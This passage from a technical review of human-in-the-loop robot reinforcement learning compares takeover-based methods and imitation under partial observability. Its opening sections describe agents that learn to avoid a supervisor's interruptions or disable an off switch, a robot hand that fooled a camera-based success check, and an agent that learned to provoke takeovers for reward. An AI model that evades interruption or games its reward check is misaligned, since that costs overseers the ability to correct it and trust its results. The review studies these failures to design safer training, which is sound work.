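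Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, computes its target from the action that comes next, even when that action is the supervisor's stop. Its estimate for the short route is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot takes the detour. Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm, uses the best available next action instead. Its estimate for the short route remains 0.9, so the robot keeps taking the short route past the supervisor.

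Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in general. They were concerned that an agent that loses reward when interrupted may learn to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling its off switch. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change the policy it learns in the long run, so it learns neither to prevent nor to seek them. According to *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a summary by the AI safety research institute MIRI, they prove that Q-learning already has this property and that a simple change gives it to Sarsa. Because the property concerns the long run, it doesn't guarantee much about a robot's first hour of training, when the critic's estimates are still poor.

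RLIF deliberately penalises the agent for causing takeovers, and a designer with a task reward can choose whether to do the same. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to evade its supervisor, but training also makes no use of the human's judgement about when things were going wrong.

Researchers have studied human intervention as a way to make reinforcement learning safer since at least *Trial without Error* (2017). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) considers the broader case in which the action executed can differ from the one the agent chose. When they differ, the program has to record the executed action. If it stored the robot's rejected action with the result of the human's action, the critic would learn that the movement that drops the peg inserts it. The value of that movement would rise to 1 and the value of the earlier mistake to 0.9, even with a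 one-step target.

### HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which several recent robot systems build on or are compared with. A person watches the robot learn and takes over when necessary. The reward comes from a classifier that detects whether the task succeeded. This classifier is a proxy for success, so a robot could in principle learn to fool it, like the robot hand that placed itself between the object and the camera.

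*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) stores all transitions in an online buffer and also copies the human's corrections into a second buffer, which starts with demonstrations. Each training batch draws from both buffers, so human actions make up a larger share of the batch than of the online steps. For example, if the human controls a fifth of the online steps and each batch takes half its transitions from each buffer, human actions make up 60 per cent of the batch.

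HIL-SERL gives no bonus for human actions and has no separate imitation loss. The corrections influence the robot mainly through the critic, which learns that they led to reward.

The amount of human control it used varied considerably between studies. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained it on five robot-arm tasks, where it reached an average success rate of 81 per cent and the human controlled 34.3 per cent of the training steps. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, from the same research group, it reached 84 per cent on five partly different tasks, but the human controlled 54.0 per cent of the steps.

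Both comparisons include wiping a whiteboard. HIL-SERL succeeded in 85 per cent of tests in each, but the human took 30.5 per cent of the steps in one and 63.1 per cent in the other. Much of this difference may come from how readily the operator steps in, so the human effort in such comparisons is hard to interpret.

### How people intervene in practice

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, examined what human supervisors do. Eight people with experience of controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference policy and critic for each task to judge the actions.

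They found that people took over in response to a lack of progress rather than to single bad actions. As measured by the reference critic, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times, but the value of its state had stopped rising or had fallen over the preceding steps. The protocol may have contributed to this result, because participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

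Progress was also far from a complete explanation of takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model that predicts takeovers from the change in value over the previous nine steps and tested it on held-out data. The table compares it with a model that reacts to single bad actions, as in the RLIF experiments, and with random guesses.

| Model of the supervisor | Predicted takeovers that were correct | Actual takeovers it predicted |
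|---|---|---|
| Progress over several steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random guesses | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model was the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong.

RLIF penalises the last action before a takeover. If people take over in response to several steps of stalled progress, that action may be no worse than those before it. The simulated supervisor used also changed which algorithms looked best. HG-DAgger did relatively well with a supervisor that reacts to single bad actions, while HIL-SERL did better with one that intervenes at random. Results from simulated supervisors, including most of the evidence for RLIF, may therefore not carry over to people.

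The corrections were often poor. The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant and task. About 83 per cent of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have made, and 30 per cent left the task further from completion.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated how many steps the robot would need to finish the task after each action, compared with the best action in the same state. The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. These figures could exaggerate the difference. A single arm movement would rarely triple the remaining time unless the robot was already close to its goal or dropped something. The reference critic learned from experience with its own policy, so it may undervalue actions that this policy would not take.

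Finally, people often pursued a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot learned to grasp it from the right. Both solutions earn the same reward, but a heavily weighted behaviour-cloning term could pull the robot towards a mixture of the two.

### Q-OIL's bonus and its two critics

Q-OIL treats corrections as suggestions about where to explore. It adds a small bonus $b$ to the reward for every step under human control, which distinguishes the human's actions from the robot's before the robot has earned much reward. In most of the experiments, $b$ was 0.025, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task.

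With a single critic, this bonus would spread to the actions that led to the takeover. The amount can be large. With a discount factor of 0.99, a takeover of 50 steps collects bonuses with a total value of

$$0.025 \times \frac{1-0.99^{50}}{1-0.99} \approx 0.99,$$

which is about as much as completing the task immediately. The robot could then learn to provoke takeovers, as Peng and colleagues' agent did when human actions earned a reward.

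To prevent this, Q-OIL has two critics. A task critic learns from the task reward alone, and an optimistic critic also receives the bonus. Their targets are

$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',\pi(s')),$$

$$y_{\text{opt}} = r + b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{human in control}] + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',\pi(s')).$$

Both targets use the task critic to value the next state, so the bonus for a human action never affects the value of an earlier action. In the peg example, the human's insertion gets an optimistic value of 1.025, but the mistake that tilted the peg still gets 0 as long as the robot would drop the peg.

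The actor maximises the optimistic critic's value plus a behaviour-cloning (BC) term of weight 0.1 on the human's corrections. Without the bonus, the method would be ordinary off-policy learning with a BC term. Teegavarapu and colleagues use that method as a baseline, so their comparison shows what the bonus contributes.

They argue that the bonus fades as takeovers become rarer, because it then appears in a smaller share of the training data. This is only partly true for any particular action. If a human took an action 20 times and the robot later repeats it 180 times in the same state, the average bonus falls from 0.025 to 0.0025. If the robot never takes that action, the bonus stays at 0.025. But the resulting bias is small. Close to the goal, a bonus of 0.025 can make the human's action look better than one that finishes one or two steps sooner, but not one that finishes three steps sooner.

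In simulation, the method's success rate with separate critics was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, but with a single critic, performance fell as the bonus increased. On a 20-by-20 grid, the single critic gave high values to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on its way to the goal.

### Results with Q-OIL

Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs of 8,000 or 12,000 steps each. Q-OIL achieved the highest success rates and needed the fewest takeovers. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn the tasks in the time available, but this may reflect the short training runs more than what these methods can eventually achieve.

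In tests with simulated supervisors, all the methods did worse when the corrections were poor, but Q-OIL's performance fell the least. HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL when the supervisor always succeeded at the task. Q-OIL's advantage was largest when the supervisor succeeded only about half the time.

One person supervised a real robot arm as it learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the baselines', with almost 30 per cent less human effort. Each evaluation had only 10 or 20 attempts.

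Two further tasks used a two-armed robot, which had to insert a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in one task and pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in the other. Teegavarapu and colleagues started with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They fine-tuned it on 25 demonstrations, froze it, and trained a small policy to correct its movements.

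| Task | Method | Completed | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag assembly | BC plus reinforcement learning | 0 of 30 | 25.2% |
| Bag assembly | Q-OIL | 15 of 30 | 18.1% |
| Coffee pouring | BC plus reinforcement learning | 3 of 10 | 23.8% |
| Coffee pouring | Q-OIL | 7 of 10 | 10.7% |

The difference between 50 and 0 per cent on the bag task is too large to be due to chance in the test attempts. However, it appears to come from one training run per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The difference between 70 and 30 per cent on the coffee task is weaker evidence. With ten attempts each, two policies that both succeed half the time would differ by at least 40 percentage points in about 12 per cent of comparisons.

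Both methods learned to pick up the bottle and hand over the test tube much more reliably than the pretrained model alone. Q-OIL's advantage was in the later, harder parts, such as stretching the pocket open.

### Hesitant and imprecise corrections

Poor corrections are a greater problem with humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), the operator wears motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset, and the robot copies the operator's body and hand movements. The operator has to match the robot's pose before taking over and gets little tactile feedback, so even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hand back before correcting the mistake.

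*ROVE* deals with both this hesitation and the credit problem through the reward. Each step normally costs 1 point, and success ends the episode at no cost. A takeover adds a penalty of 500 points, which the learner records at the end of the hesitant phase. Suppose the operator hesitates for 30 steps and then completes the task in 70. Without discounting, the rewards add up as follows:

| Starting from | Penalty at the end of hesitation | Penalty when the takeover begins |
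|---|---|---|
| Robot's last step before the takeover | −599 | −599 |
| First hesitant step | −598 | −99 |
| First step of the actual recovery | −69 | −69 |

The second column assumes that the penalty replaces the reward for the robot's last step, so its total is −500 − 30 − 69 = −599. Both versions prevent the robot's mistake from earning full credit for the rescue. The later penalty also keeps the hesitant movements from looking almost as good as the recovery.

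The critic learns from these rewards with a loss that gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones, so that clumsy recoveries don't lead it to predict failure for every recovery. The critic also learns from videos of people performing the task. The robot's policy then trains on its own actions and the human's, with each short sequence labelled by whether it seemed to improve progress.

HG-DAgger, which simply imitates the takeovers, did worse on both tasks in the study than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations, and the robot often moved hesitantly under it. With *ROVE*, the success rate rose over three rounds of data collection, from 45 to 80 per cent for erasing a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent for putting bread into a toaster. Each round also added data, so these increases don't isolate the effect of the reward design.

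*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when corrections only move the robot out of danger. Its method pulls the actor towards the human's action and away from the action the human rejected, while the critic learns from the task reward. The paper compares this method with SiLRI, which trains a separate policy to imitate the takeovers and keeps the actor close to that policy.

The task was to pick up a sandbag and move it. When the human brought the robot back near a good path, OHP-RL succeeded 68 per cent of the time and SiLRI 66 per cent. When the human instead moved the robot to a safe area that didn't bring it closer to the goal, success fell to 52 per cent for OHP-RL and 30 per cent for SiLRI. This is consistent with Q-OIL's results, since SiLRI relies more on the exact corrective action. But OHP-RL also lost 16 percentage points, so it still benefits from corrections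 that advance the task.

The same study shows that these tasks depend heavily on the reward. HACO, which learns from takeovers without one, never pressed a bell, pushed a ball to its target in 6 per cent of tests and moved the sandbag in 4 per cent. OHP-RL succeeded in 100, 70 and 68 per cent of tests respectively. HACO had learned to drive in simulators, where the human corrected long stretches of continuous behaviour, so it may not fail at other kinds of task.

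### Reducing the supervisor's work

One way to reduce takeovers is to predict them. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-joint robot hand using a system called WHIRL. A small network predicts what will happen on the next step, including the probability that the human will take over. The actor receives a penalty of 0.4 times this probability, plus penalties for actions that seem likely to end the episode or whose outcome is uncertain.

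WHIRL's takeover prediction affects only the actor, not the critic's target. Yin and colleagues explain that a takeover reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real danger. If the prediction were part of the reward, the critic would let these habits influence the value of every earlier action. RLIF does spread its takeover penalty to earlier actions, which lets a car learn to slow down long before a takeover. WHIRL discourages only actions that seem likely to cause a takeover on the next step, so it is less able to teach early avoidance, but a mistaken prediction does less damage.

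On all five tasks, WHIRL succeeded more often than a similar method without the predictive network. Each policy had 20 or 30 attempts without human help.

| Task | Without predictions | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a Lego piece | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Open a drawer | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open a drawer, insert an object and close it | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

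These improvements come from the whole predictive network, which also helps to train the critic. When Yin and colleagues removed only the takeover penalty on two tasks, the robot took longer to reach the point where it hardly needed help, so the penalty contributed to the lower human effort.

The reported fall in human control of up to 84 per cent refers to the last five training episodes of the drawer task, in which the human controlled 1.8 per cent of the steps with WHIRL and 11.3 per cent without the predictions. Total supervision time did not necessarily fall by 84 per cent. Each result comes from one training run with one operator, who took over only when the robot was about to drop the object or leave its workspace. A more cautious operator would produce different predictions.

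A program can also take over instead of a person. Deng and colleagues' system, UniIntervene, monitors whether the estimated value of the robot's situation keeps rising. If progress stalls for long enough, the system looks up a promising state from earlier takeovers and steers the robot towards a similar one. It reacts less strongly when the robot is nearly finished, because it weights a lack of progress by how far the estimated value is from 1. The same lack of progress therefore counts six times as much at a value of 0.4, which is 0.6 away, as at 0.9, which is 0.1 away.

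This trigger resembles the human behaviour in the Q-OIL study. Its value estimates come from recorded successes and failures, so they avoid the problem of data in which every run ends well. Adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL reduced human control from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent of training steps and raised average success from 81 to 88 per cent, with 20 test attempts per task.

Lin and colleagues' later version, UniIntervene++, learns during training which of three controllers to use: the robot's own policy, one that steers the arm back to a successful demonstration, or a program that plans movements for the specific task. The system receives the task reward minus a penalty for each use of either assisting controller.

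A reliable assistant can prevent such a system from detecting that the robot has improved. UniIntervene++ therefore regularly makes the robot work alone, and lengthens these periods if the robot does well. Working alone may also produce some of the failures required to train the critic to value mistakes correctly, although Lin and colleagues did not test the effect of these periods separately.

On average, people controlled 0.77 per cent of the training steps, compared with 54.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, and success rose from 84 to 90 per cent. But the robot still received help in 56 per cent of the steps, almost always from the automated controllers. On a task that involved moving a ring, the robot's own policy controlled 36 per cent of the steps at the start of training and 91 per cent by the end.

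Much of the human work shifted from supervising the robot to providing a program that could already perform a large part of the task. When Lin and colleagues removed this program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, because the robot hardly ever reached the reward without human help. Providing a program can save time if the robot needs long training, but it is less useful when nobody knows how to program the task.

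### A preference missing from the reward

In nearly all these robot tasks, the reward is sparse but correct. Higher success rates therefore show that takeovers help a robot find the reward, but they don't show that takeovers can correct a wrong one. The same is true of many of the gains from BC terms.

Mo and colleagues' bell task comes closest to testing this. The reward is 1 for pressing the bell and 0 otherwise. The operator also wanted the robot to approach from above, because moving sideways near the bell is unsafe and can tip it over. The reward doesn't depend on the direction of approach, so the robot has to learn this preference from the takeovers.

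OHP-RL controls the strength of this preference with a gate $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In states where the human took over, the gate's target is

$$\beta_{\text{target}} = \sigma\big(Q(s,a_h) - Q(s,a)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $a_h$ is the human's action and $a$ the action the robot would now choose. If both ways of pressing the bell are equally good under the reward, the target is 0.5 and the human's preference still counts. If the sideways approach is worth 0.1 more because it is faster, the target falls only to about 0.48. The filter that Nair and colleagues used would switch imitation off completely in that case.

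The gate also has a target of zero in states where the robot acted alone. If a state occurs equally often with and without a takeover, the two targets of 0.5 and 0 average to 0.25. A supervisor who misses many sideways approaches would therefore weaken the preference.

Tests of simpler versions suggest that this reduction is important. With a constant gate of 0.5, the robot pressed the bell in 76 per cent of tests. When the gate could fall in states without takeovers but always had a target of 0.5 in the others, the robot succeeded in 100 per cent of tests, as it did with the full method. Comparing Q-values mainly made the robot faster, cutting the average time from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds. Without the actor's reinforcement-learning objective, the robot succeeded in 34 per cent of tests.

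Mo and colleagues show paths in which the robot approached the bell from above when trained with OHP-RL but moved sideways near it when trained without the preference. They did not report how often each method made unsafe movements. Four of the six methods pressed the bell in at least 98 per cent of tests, so readers can't tell from the success rates whether the robot had learned the operator's preference or only how to earn the reward.

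## When the learner cannot see what the human sees

Takeovers can teach a robot to press a bell from above because the robot can observe its own direction of approach. If the human reacts to something the agent's sensors miss, the agent cannot connect the human's actions to what prompted them. Human guidance therefore helps less often with an incomplete observation than with a wrong reward, and it can make the agent perform worse than it would by learning from the reward alone.

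### The two-door example

Suppose an agent has to open one of two doors, each equally likely to be the right one. The right door gives a reward of 10, and the wrong one gives a penalty of 100. For a penalty of 1, the agent can first look through a window that shows which door is right. A human who can see through the doors always opens the right one, gets the reward of 10, and never uses the window.

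The human opens the left door in half of the recordings and the right door in the other half, and nothing in the clone's input distinguishes these cases. The clone therefore opens a door at random and averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Looking first would earn 10 − 1 = 9.

Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, define the optimality gap as the difference between the best return possible with the learner's observations and the return from imitation. Here the gap is 9 − (−45) = 54. Seeing through the doors would raise the best possible return by only 1, so nearly all of the clone's loss comes from copying someone who didn't need to look.

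The reward in this example is correct, and an agent trained on it alone could learn to look. Adding a BC term makes this harder. If the agent looks with probability $p$ and otherwise opens a door at random, its return is $9p - 45(1-p)$, and the cloning loss on the human's first action is $-\log\frac{1-p}{2}$. If this loss has weight $w$, the best policy for the combined objective opens a door without looking with probability $w/54$, and its return is $9-w$.

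| BC weight $w$ | How often the agent looks | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9 |
| 1 | 98% | 8 |
| 27 | 50% | −18 |
| 54 or more | never | −45 |

In the earlier speed example, a suitable imitation weight corrected the proxy's error. Here every positive weight lowers the final return, although imitation might still speed up early learning. Filters and falling weights, which removed useful human influence when the reward was wrong, therefore help here. Adjusting a single weight can't fix both a wrong reward and a missing variable.

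Human data can also mislead the critic. Every door the human opened earned a reward of 10, so a critic whose input doesn't show what is behind the doors learns to value opening either one at 10, which is more than the 9 for looking first. The agent's own random openings correct this, because their average reward is −45. If the human accounts for a share $h$ of the openings in the buffer, the critic's estimate settles at $10h - 45(1-h)$. This exceeds 9 only if $h$ is above about 98 per cent, as it is in offline learning from human recordings alone.

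Copying can be a poor strategy even when the best policy doesn't involve looking. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a door problem in which imitation leads to random choices and earns 0.75, while always opening the left door would earn 1. This would happen if the reward for a correct choice were 2 for the left door and only 1 for the right. The clone reproduces how often the teacher opens each door without taking the size of the rewards into account.

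### Which hidden variables cause harm

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) explains when a hidden variable prevents cloning from working. In its example, the learner has to work out how a car should follow the one in front, using drone footage of motorway traffic.

In the first version, the hidden variable is the driver's operating error, which affects the outcome only by changing how the driver accelerates. The driver accelerates 90 per cent of the time and earns an average reward of $0.9\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is an unknown constant. A clone that also accelerates 90 per cent of the time earns the same average reward.

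In the second version, the driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone footage doesn't show. The car in front slows down half the time. Let $U$ be 1 when it does and 0 otherwise. The driver accelerates ($X=1$) only when $U=0$, and the reward is $\alpha$ when exactly one of $X$ and $U$ is 1. The driver therefore always earns $\alpha$. The clone also accelerates half the time, but at random, so it averages $0.5\alpha$.

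The difference is that the braking of the car in front, which causes the tail light to come on, affects both the driver's action and its result. Such a variable is an unobserved confounder. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a clone matches the expert's return if there are no unobserved confounders and the clone's input includes every recorded variable that directly influences the expert's action. The proof doesn't require the learner to know the reward, so cloning can make up for a missing reward. The guarantee no longer holds when a confounder is unobserved.

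The conditions are stricter than necessary. If drivers reacted only to the shrinking distance between the cars, which the drone records, a clone could match them even though the braking remained hidden. Bareinboim and colleagues give a more general test that covers such cases. For each action, either the action must have no effect on the outcome once the later actions follow the learned policy, or the learner's inputs must account for every hidden link between the action and the outcome. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that checks whether imitation is possible over several actions. Its motivating example is a driver who hears car horns that are missing from visual data.

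These tests require a causal diagram, so the designer has to know which hidden variables might matter. They also concern the worst case. When Bareinboim and colleagues generated random models from four causal diagrams, even clones with badly chosen inputs performed within 0.27 per cent of the expert on average. For one diagram, no choice of inputs provided a guarantee, yet the average gap was only 0.19 per cent. A hidden confounder is therefore not always a serious problem, and how much it matters depends on how strongly it affects the right choice and how bad a wrong choice is.

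### When extra inputs make a clone worse

Giving the learner more information can make it perform worse, because a clone may rely on the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. But when the clone drives alone, the light comes on only if the car is already braking. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

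*CIVIL* (2025) gives a similar example from robotics. If a cup always stands next to a bowl during the demonstrations, a robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. It will then fail when someone moves the bowl.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by adding the previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. The clones with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered the score in play, so a designer who checked only prediction accuracy would have chosen the worse policy.

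They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in Grand Theft Auto V. A clone with access to the car's past positions predicted the human's actions better than one without, but it covered about half the distance and needed an average of 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. It also had more collisions, 6.5 compared with 3.4, although these figures varied widely.

Past actions are good predictors of the next action because people rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. If a driver changes action once every 20 steps, a policy that repeats the last action is right 95 per cent of the time, but a car with this policy never pulls away from a standstill. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

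Yet a history can also contain the missing information. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which the learner gradually finds out what the expert knew from the start. Suppose the driver knows that a van is heavily loaded but the agent doesn't. After braking gently a few times, the agent could infer the load from how slowly the van responds.

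Training only on recordings can prevent the agent from learning this. In the recordings, hard braking is a reliable sign of a heavy load, because the driver knew the load. When the clone drives alone, its first action is a guess, but it treats that guess as the driver's. If it brakes gently, it infers that the van is light and keeps braking gently. Swamy and colleagues call this latching, and they prove that imitation methods that train on the learner's own runs can recover better from wrong first actions.

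They describe methods that train only on the expert's recordings as off-policy. An off-policy reinforcement learner that also practises and stores its own runs is closer in this respect to their on-policy methods, because it can learn that its own past actions reveal nothing about the load. A behaviour-cloning term computed only on human recordings still encourages latching.

de Haan and colleagues try to solve causal confusion by finding out which inputs actually cause the expert's actions. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs, so a network with 10 inputs covers 1,024 possible explanations of the expert's behaviour. They then ask the expert what to do in states where these explanations disagree, or run the different policies and compare their returns. The second option requires a reward, and a wrong reward could favour the wrong explanation.

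Takeovers could provide similar evidence. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian and the human takes over, the data include someone starting to brake while the light is off. But neither takeovers nor de Haan and colleagues' method can help the policy use a variable missing from its input.

### Learning from an expert who sees more

In simulation, researchers often train a robot using a privileged teacher, an expert with information the robot won't have when it works alone. The teacher may be a program with access to the complete map, while the robot has only its camera images.

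Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that an imitator learns the average of the teacher's actions over all the states that look the same to it. They call the difference between teacher and imitator the imitation gap. They varied how far the learner and teacher could see in a grid where the learner had to find a goal. Cloning worked almost perfectly when both could see equally far. When the teacher could see even slightly further, the learner's performance fell sharply, so a teacher that performs better can produce a worse learner.

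Their method, ADVISOR, reduces imitation in states where the learner can't reproduce the teacher's choice. It trains an auxiliary policy by imitation alone and measures its distance $d(s)$ from the teacher, using KL divergence. The loss for the main policy is

$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + (1-w(s))\,L_{\text{RL}}, \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha d(s)}.$$

In the two-door example, before the agent looks, the auxiliary policy opens each door with probability 0.5, while the teacher is certain which one to open, so the divergence is $\ln 2$. With $\alpha = 8$, the weight on imitation is $2^{-8}$, or 0.4 per cent. After the agent looks, the auxiliary policy can learn to match the teacher, and the weight rises to 1. The agent then learns from the reward that it should look, and from the teacher which door to open.

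Weihs and colleagues tested this in a similar problem called Poisoned Doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but requires a long code. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher is told which is which. They also tested ADVISOR in two realistic indoor simulators, where the agent had to reach a given point or find a given type of object. The table shows the reward in Poisoned Doors and the success rates in the other tasks.

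| Training | Poisoned Doors | Reaching a point | Finding an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Both, without adaptive weights | −0.17 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

Only ADVISOR learned to use the door with the code. In the object task, it learned faster than reinforcement learning alone and took somewhat more efficient routes, but it succeeded slightly less often. Imitation more than halved the success rate in that task, so the imitation gap evidently matters in realistic tasks as well.

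ADVISOR can reduce the weight on imitation too late. Suppose the window is at the start of a corridor and the doors are at the end. The teacher always walks past the window, and the learner can copy this perfectly, so the weight stays at 1 there. It falls only at the doors, after the agent has passed the window. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in a maze where pressing a button revealed the goal. An off-policy version of ADVISOR did no better there than pure imitation.

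### Adjusting the pull towards the expert

The method of Nguyen and colleagues, COSIL, makes the penalty for departing from the expert part of the reward. It extends soft actor-critic with the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t - \alpha\,D\big(\mu(s_t),\pi(h_t)\big)\right)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the expert, which sees the full state $s_t$, and $\pi$ is the learner, which has only its history of observations and actions $h_t$. The divergence $D$ is the squared distance between their actions when actions are continuous. The designer sets a target for the average divergence. The algorithm raises $\alpha$ when the learner is further from the expert than this target and lowers it when the learner is closer.

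Because the critic also counts future penalties, the learner has a reason to gather information even apart from the task reward. In one test, a car has to reach a green flag to its left or right, and only a visit to a blue flag reveals which side is correct. The expert knows the side and drives there at full power, an action of either −1 or 1. The penalty is the squared distance between the learner's action and the expert's. A learner that remains uncertain can stay at 0, for a penalty of 1 per step, or 160 over a full 160-step episode. If the blue flag is 20 steps away and the learner drives there at full power, it matches the expert half the time and has a penalty of 4 the other half. That averages 2 per step, or 40 in total, and afterwards the learner can copy the expert without penalty. An ordinary BC term covers only the current step, so it favours standing still.

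Nguyen and colleagues compared COSIL with several other methods in six simulated tasks, with four seeds per method. COSIL did about as well as an off-policy version of ADVISOR in three tasks and considerably better in the other three. Soft actor-critic with a fixed BC weight often did little better than pure imitation, even though the team tried nine weights in each task. Training first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning also worked poorly, because performance dropped suddenly at the switch.

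They also tested a real robot arm that had to find out by touch which of two identical-looking blocks it could move. COSIL picked the correct block in 8 of 10 attempts and ADVISOR in 6 of 10. In simulation, both had managed 9 of 10. Nguyen and colleagues expect more attempts to show similar success rates, so the test is evidence that such policies can transfer to a real robot, but not that COSIL is better.

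The target divergence has to suit the task. When the expert's route was also nearly optimal for the learner, plain cloning beat both adaptive methods. For the opposite case, Nguyen and colleagues changed a task in which a robot finger has to find the larger of two bumps. They added a penalty of 100 for doing what the sighted expert does, which is to settle on the larger bump without first touching the smaller one. Soft actor-critic without guidance then beat COSIL, and ADVISOR failed to learn. This resembles the two-door example, where copying the expert also loses a lot of reward.

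TGRL, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, sets the weight by checking whether the teacher is helping. It trains one policy with the teacher and the task reward and another with the task reward alone, storing the experience of both in a shared replay buffer. The weight on imitation is $\alpha/(1+\lambda)$, and after each round of training the algorithm updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\left[J(\pi_{\text{guided}})-J(\pi_{\text{reward only}})\right],$$

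where $J$ is the expected task return, $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda$ cannot fall below zero. The weight therefore rises when the guided policy earns more and falls when it earns less.

In the hardest test, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen using only touch and its joint positions. The teacher also knew the pen's position, so it never had to feel for the pen. Reinforcement learning alone succeeded in 47 per cent of trials, imitation in 54 per cent and TGRL in 73 per cent, close to the teacher's 78 per cent. No fixed weight that Shenfeld and colleagues tried did as well. In the maze with the button, TGRL always reached the goal, even when the teacher succeeded only 40 per cent of the time.

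All these methods use the reward to decide when the agent should depart from the teacher. In the earlier speed example, the reward-only policy earns more proxy reward than any policy that drives closer to the human's speed, so TGRL would keep reducing the weight on imitation until the car drove at 30 m/s. The methods suit tasks with an incomplete observation only when the reward is correct.

Another solution is to change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains teacher and learner together and penalises the teacher for acting in ways the learner can't imitate. In the two-door example, opening a door immediately earns the teacher 10, whereas looking first earns 9 but is something the learner can copy. The teacher would look first if the penalty for opening a door immediately were greater than 1. A designer can't retrain a person in this way, but could ask human demonstrators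 to rely only on the robot's camera images.

### The part of the gap that no algorithm can close

Even the best adaptive method can't earn 10 in the two-door example. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the error that remains because no available policy matches the expert from errors caused by limited data or poor optimisation. More computation or a better algorithm can't reduce the first kind, called misspecification error. One common cause, according to the paper, is that a self-driving car and a human driver perceive the road differently.

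They also show that, without further assumptions about the task, the number of interactions needed to learn to imitate the expert can grow exponentially with the task's length, even if the learner can ask the expert how good any action is. For tasks with more structure, they prove that the loss from misspecification is at most $H\epsilon_\Pi$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon_\Pi$ measures how far the learner's available policies fall short of the best possible improvement in the states the expert visits. Since $\epsilon_\Pi$ lies between 0 and $H$, the bound for a task of 100 steps is 100 if $\epsilon_\Pi = 1$ but 10,000 in the worst case.

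A variable the learner can't observe can make $\epsilon_\Pi$ large if the best action depends on it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues instead tested learners that couldn't follow the expert's path. In one experiment they blocked the expert's route through a maze, and in others they barred the learner from part of the maze or gave the learner and expert different limb lengths. Their results show that practising from suitable starting states can help in such cases, but not whether it helps when the learner can't observe the reason for the expert's choice.

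### Takeovers for reasons the agent cannot observe

A human supervisor is a privileged teacher who acts only some of the time. Suppose a car approaches a junction where, 5 per cent of the time, a cyclist is coming from a side the car's camera doesn't cover. The supervisor sees the cyclist and brakes. These approaches look the same to the agent as all the others, so the takeovers appear random. Simulated false stops had a similar effect in the earlier lander tests, but here every takeover is justified.

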